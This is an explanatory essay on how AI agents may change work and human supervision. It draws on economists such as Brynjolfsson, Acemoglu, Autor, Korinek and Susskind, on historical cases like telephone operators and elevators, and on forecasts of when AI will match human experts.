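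AI is also getting better at the judgement still left to people. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The test covered only difficult points, so it does not show that Claude would choose better throughout a project, and choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

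People outside AI companies also delegate important work to AI, rather than giving it only trivial tasks and keeping the important decisions for themselves. Researchers examined about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved handing over consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People who delegate a task may still review the result before accepting it.

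An AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model. In the shop example, both might miss the case where a payment goes through after the page has timed out. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model for the review and by requiring an engineer to read any change that affects payments, though not one that only changes the colour of a button. The engineer's workload depends on how many changes the rules and the AI reviewer send them, and a mistake in any other change reaches customers before a person has read the code.

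## Whether AI will follow the earlier cases

Engineers who direct AI agents could keep that work for decades, as pilots have kept theirs alongside the autopilot, or they could lose it once AI can check other AI's work. Economists disagree about which is more likely, partly because some assume that AI will keep needing people to direct it, while others expect it to learn to direct itself.

### Fleets of agents

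In the Time essay that proposed "Chief Question Officers", Brynjolfsson also predicts that by 2050 most people will command more AI agents than today's largest multinational companies have employees. The agents would design products, write code and negotiate with suppliers, even while the person in charge slept.

The argument relies on an economic rule about complements, which are things people use together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. AI is making it cheap to carry out tasks, so Brynjolfsson expects value to move to deciding what to do and judging the result. Trying out a new product would also cost far less, so more people could start businesses and direct agents in them.

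This works only while people are better than AI at asking questions and judging results. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics. The podcaster Patel (2026) quotes Ord in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* and replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without being able to ask such questions. People may therefore continue to ask the questions but lose most of the work of answering them.

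A fleet of agents could also be too large for one person to supervise in Sheridan's sense. If someone commanded two million agents, about as many as Walmart has employees, giving each one minute of attention a year would take about 33,000 hours, or full-time work for 16 people. Other agents would have to do nearly all the checking, and the person's position would be closer to a shareholder's than to an operator's.

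According to MIT Sloan, the economist Christian Catalini says the cost of automation is falling steeply while the cost of human checking hardly changes, because people need time to read and think. AI agents therefore finish work faster than people can audit it. That could raise the pay of people who check the work, but it also gives companies a strong reason to check less or have AI do the checking.

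In a published discussion, *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force*, Daron Acemoglu calls the idea that agents will do much of the work under human supervision "very unrealistic", because there is a lot that AI cannot do and will not be able to do soon. He adds that it would be "a horrible thing" if it were realistic. Brynjolfsson does not treat this outcome as inevitable either, and warns of a "Turing Trap", in which companies use AI merely to imitate and replace people, lowering wages and concentrating power.

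### AI designed to help workers

If the outcome is a choice, people need a way to judge which technologies are better. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a technology as pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do.

They distinguish five kinds of technological change. A technology can make workers better at their existing tasks, make machines better at theirs, or move tasks from workers to machines. It can also let less expert workers do what used to require an expert, or create new tasks for people. Only creating new tasks is pro-worker in every case. Network cables and fibre optics, for example, gave electricians new systems to install, which required new knowledge. A tool that only makes electricians faster could reduce the number of electricians employed if customers don't want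 much more wiring.

Aircraft mechanics illustrate how much the design of an AI tool matters. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and the job requires vocational training and federal certification. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that uses a hard-hat camera to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. Another tool, for trained mechanics, recommends tests, advises on regulations, fills in the paperwork and generates realistic faults to practise on. Both would help an airline maintain its aircraft, but only the second requires a mechanic's expertise. Practising on the simulated faults would also help with the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

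Some expect AI to be better at assisting people than at replacing them. Conventional software follows fixed rules, so companies can trust it with routine tasks but not with tasks that call for judgement. AI can handle tasks that call for judgement, but it makes mistakes. It would have to be almost flawless to work alone, but it can be useful as an assistant without being perfect, as a stethoscope is.

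That argument is strong for surgery but weaker for work where mistakes do little harm or another system catches them. Employers also compare the machine with the worker, who makes mistakes too. Waymo's cars still need human help, but the company has one assistant on duty for dozens of cars. If AI becomes more reliable, employers will have even less reason to keep a person beside it.

Acemoglu and colleagues think companies will invest too little in pro-worker AI because they see more profit in automation, and because many developers' highest goal is a machine that exceeds all human abilities. They consider nine policy directions, including stronger antitrust enforcement, legal protection for workers' expertise and tax reform. The American corporate tax code favours spending on machinery over spending on training, according to Conversable Economist's summary of the paper.

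A 2009 American law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that a government can speed up a technology's adoption, but it is weaker evidence that officials can tell in advance whether a technology will help workers or replace them.

In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell which uses of AI are pro-worker. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, he points out, so giving more people the same abilities can make those abilities less valuable. Schools made reading and writing more common, yet few people consider universal education bad for workers. An AI teaching aid might lead a school to hire more teachers, or it might let people with less training do the job. Signal control in elevators was just as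 hard to classify, since it helped operators and also made them easier to replace. Gans also objects that the proposed policies do not address any specific market failure.

### Which tasks go first

Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) offers a more specific way to predict what happens to a job. In their model, an occupation's tasks need different amounts of expertise, and each worker has to be able to do all of them. For example, many professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

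Suppose 40 of every 100 workers can calculate stock prices and 90 can count boxes. A job that includes both tasks is open to 40 of them. If a computer calculates the prices, the job is open to 90, so pay falls and employment can grow. If the computer counts the boxes instead, workers spend more of their time calculating prices. This makes their expertise more productive and raises their pay, but in the model, fewer people qualify for the changed job.

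To test this, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official task descriptions, so that the measure did not depend on their own opinion of which tasks were difficult. A word indicates expertise if it is rare in ordinary English and belongs to a predictable field, such as plumbing or engineering. They compared descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The two catalogues worded the same tasks differently, so they used software to measure how close two descriptions were in meaning, and counted a task as removed or added if it had no close match.

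Across 303 occupations, pay fell relative to the average where expert tasks disappeared or simple ones were added, and rose where expert tasks were added or simple ones disappeared. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay. The number of tasks had a separate effect: occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank. The main example is the two kinds of clerk whose pay diverged after computers arrived. Average hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

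| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks that computers took | Simple bookkeeping | Expert checks and calculations |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −31% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

The growth of warehouses probably explains some of the rise in inventory clerks, so the results for all 303 occupations are better evidence than this pair. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because computers made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them, as happened to weavers once people had enough cloth. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices. If employment fell because too few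 people qualify, training more accountants would increase it, but if employers already have all the bookkeeping they want, more training would mainly reduce pay.

Elevators fit Autor and Thompson's model fairly well. Signal control removed the operator's most expert task, and the number of operators kept growing, although taller buildings also increased demand. Dial telephones removed the simplest calls from operators' work and left fewer, older operators. But the model assumes that people in the occupation must still do the tasks that have not been automated. It can predict who benefits from one round of automation, but not whether another round will automate the remaining tasks.

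### Supervision as a task that AI can learn

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects further rounds. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), the starting assumption is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, followed soon by robots that can do any physical task. Output is then

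*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *A* is technology, *K* is traditional capital such as buildings, *L* is human labour and *M* is the labour of machines. Because *L* and *M* are added together, a machine can replace a person in any task, including supervision. If a machine can do an hour's checking for $2, no employer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than that.

Korinek lists eight reasons why people might keep some work anyway. For example, it takes time to build machines and transfer unwritten knowledge to them, customers may want human contact, and the law may require a judge or company officer to be a person. Trust in human professionals could also turn doctors, lawyers and financial advisers into a "human veneer", passing on the AI's advice knowing that their own judgement would often make it worse. They would seem to supervise the AI but would no longer improve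 the result, like firemen on diesel locomotives, who had no fire to tend.

The most durable supervisory role on the list is judging whether AI follows human values. Korinek argues that this judgment depends on people's preferences and experience rather than superior intelligence, and that if AI judged AI, its judgments could drift from what people want. But he thinks even this role may shrink as AI gets better at understanding human values, and he expects most of the other roles to be temporary.

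In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind illustrates the argument with chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. For a time, the team could beat a computer alone. Then in 2017 the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day and beat the best existing program in a 100-game match without losing a game. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything.

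Professional chess nevertheless survived and has become more popular, because spectators want to watch people play. This preference may protect chess players, musicians and athletes, but customers rarely care who supervises a payment system. Susskind also thinks that people may insist on a human judge or doctor for moral reasons. If they want a human because humans make better decisions, that reason disappears once machines do better, but a belief that a person ought to decide whatever the result can survive any improvement in machines. The rule requiring two pilots is based on safety, so regulators could drop it if they had good evidence that flying with one was as safe.

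A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. Susskind gives the example of Lionel Messi, who should play football even if he is the world's fastest knitter. Susskind and Korinek both accept the principle but point out that it guarantees people some task but not a wage they can live on. Korinek notes that horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some work, yet the combustion engine made them far less valuable.

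Korinek's wage forecasts are based on a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. The model ranks tasks by complexity and lets AI do steadily more complex ones. In the model, investment in new machines and buildings raises wages by making the remaining workers more productive, while automation pushes wages down by leaving them to compete for fewer tasks. The net effect on wages depends on whether investment or automation proceeds faster.

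| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Slow, and people always keep some tasks | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before it is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Start to collapse in year 3 |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, after which people keep some tasks | Collapse, then recover |

In one simulation in Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks and then plummet. The threshold depends on values he chose, but the pattern means that rising pay for people who direct AI would not show that the role was safe.

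All of this depends on AI becoming able to do everything, which Korinek assumes for the sake of argument. Susskind (2026) acknowledges in *A World Without Work* that past predictions of mass unemployment failed because people noticed the work machines took over and overlooked the work machines created. Susskind expects demand for human work to wither gradually rather than end suddenly, but argues only that this is possible.

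### What dial could not do

Feigenbaum and Gross compared dial with AI in their second study, which appeared in February 2024. They expected AI and other modern technologies to affect a larger share of all jobs than dial did. The share of working women whose jobs dial threatened was about the same as the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service workers.

In other respects they considered dial the more severe case. It was purely a way to replace labour, while AI can also make workers more productive. They knew of few single uses of AI that would affect a group as large as telephone operators, and they expected most employers today to act less abruptly than the exchanges did when they dismissed their local operators. Slower change would give young people more time to choose a different education or career. If towns could adjust to dial within a few years, the comparison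 is fairly reassuring.

It has become less so since the study appeared. Coding agents now affect software development, and the United States has well over a million software developers, compared with 420,000 telephone operators of all kinds in 1970. The larger difference is that a single AI technology can do many kinds of work.

A dial exchange could connect calls, but it could not calm someone reporting a fire or take dictation in a doctor's office. Automating long-distance and collect calls took separate inventions over several decades. The young women whom telephone companies no longer hired could become secretaries because no machine did that work. A language model that answers customers' questions can also handle many of the unusual requests, review another model's answers and write up a doctor's notes.

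Physical work is better protected for now. In his lecture, Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive, and most jobs have an important physical part. After the switch to dial, restaurants hired many people who would otherwise have become operators. They could similarly employ people whom offices no longer hire, though probably at lower pay.

New work is harder to predict. The Stone Center attributes the higher pay for new work to scarce expertise, and AI may struggle at first in fields with few written examples to learn from. But Korinek thinks teaching unwritten knowledge to a machine will usually be quicker than teaching it to another person, and a trained system can be copied. People could therefore have new jobs to themselves for less time. He argues that no economic law requires technology to create enough jobs, and that it has done so for two centuries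 because human labour was scarce.

### Why the famous cases mislead

The best-known examples of automation overrepresent jobs that technology replaced. The Conversable Economist post that mentions switchboard operators also uses farmers and blacksmiths to show that technology can replace jobs. Its example of a job that changed and survived is the writer's own, editing an economics journal. Few people would think of that example, because nothing dramatic happened to the job.

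Suppose 100 occupations are partially automated and 5 disappear. If writers on technology mention 4 of the 5 that disappeared but only 6 of the 95 that survived, readers will see ten cases and conclude that automation destroys 40% of occupations instead of 5%. Bessen's count, which found only one occupation lost to automation, corrects for this error, but it leaves out heavy job losses in occupations that survive.

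Researchers also have practical reasons to prefer unusual cases. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone operators partly because the job had clear boundaries and the machines arrived on known dates. They describe such sudden losses of a major occupation as rare. An occupation named after one task, such as operating an elevator, is easy to study but also unusually easy to eliminate. Software engineers and lawyers do many tasks, so their jobs are more likely to change one task at a time.

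The selection of cases can also make automation look too harmless, as the dispute over cash machines showed. Elevator operators would have looked like a similar success in 1940, after more than a decade of signal control. To count as a success, an example therefore needs a recent end date as well as a large number of jobs.

### How fast AI is spreading

AT&T took almost sixty years to convert its network to dial, but the change was sudden in each city. An operator could lose her job overnight while the next town still employed operators, and employers elsewhere had decades to create other jobs. AI is closer to the reverse, because it usually takes over a job a few tasks at a time, but a new model reaches companies in every city at once. Workers get more warning but have fewer places to go where employers still do things the old way.

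Adoption figures exaggerate how widely AI agents are used. In a PwC survey that Brynjolfsson cites, executives at 79% of companies said they were using agentic AI. A company counts the same in that figure whether one team is trying an agent or the whole business depends on agents, whereas AT&T's dial figures counted individual telephones.

AI use inside AI companies is growing much faster than dial telephone use ever did. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use coding agents most increased their daily use about sevenfold over the summer of 2026, according to Patel. Most employers are far behind, and evidence on young workers shows a hiring gap that has widened over several years rather than a sudden collapse. But if other companies adopted agents at even a tenth of that pace, they would have much less time to reorganise than telephone companies did.

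### Forecasts in November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away, but the speed of AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because laboratories mainly want methods that work, and they can test a method even if no one understands the theory behind it.

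In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the idea that today's systems can already do every office job "totally wrong". He says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are.

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed the same question in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). They disagreed most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, producing better AI that improves it further. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that this would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil sees too little evidence that better software could keep this going for long without many more chips or much more data.

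Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it. His forecasts seem to have shortened. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu put AGI about three decades away. AGI and full automation are different milestones, so we can't tell exactly how much his view has changed by comparing the two dates.

For the same reason, Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are closer than they look. AI could match the best experts years before companies had built enough robots, rewritten the rules and handed over every job. People might supervise AI during those years, some of them usefully and others as what Korinek calls a veneer. Someone who starts directing agents at 22 in 2026 would be 26 on Patel's date and 36 on Erdil's, and even at 36 would have about thirty years left before retirement.
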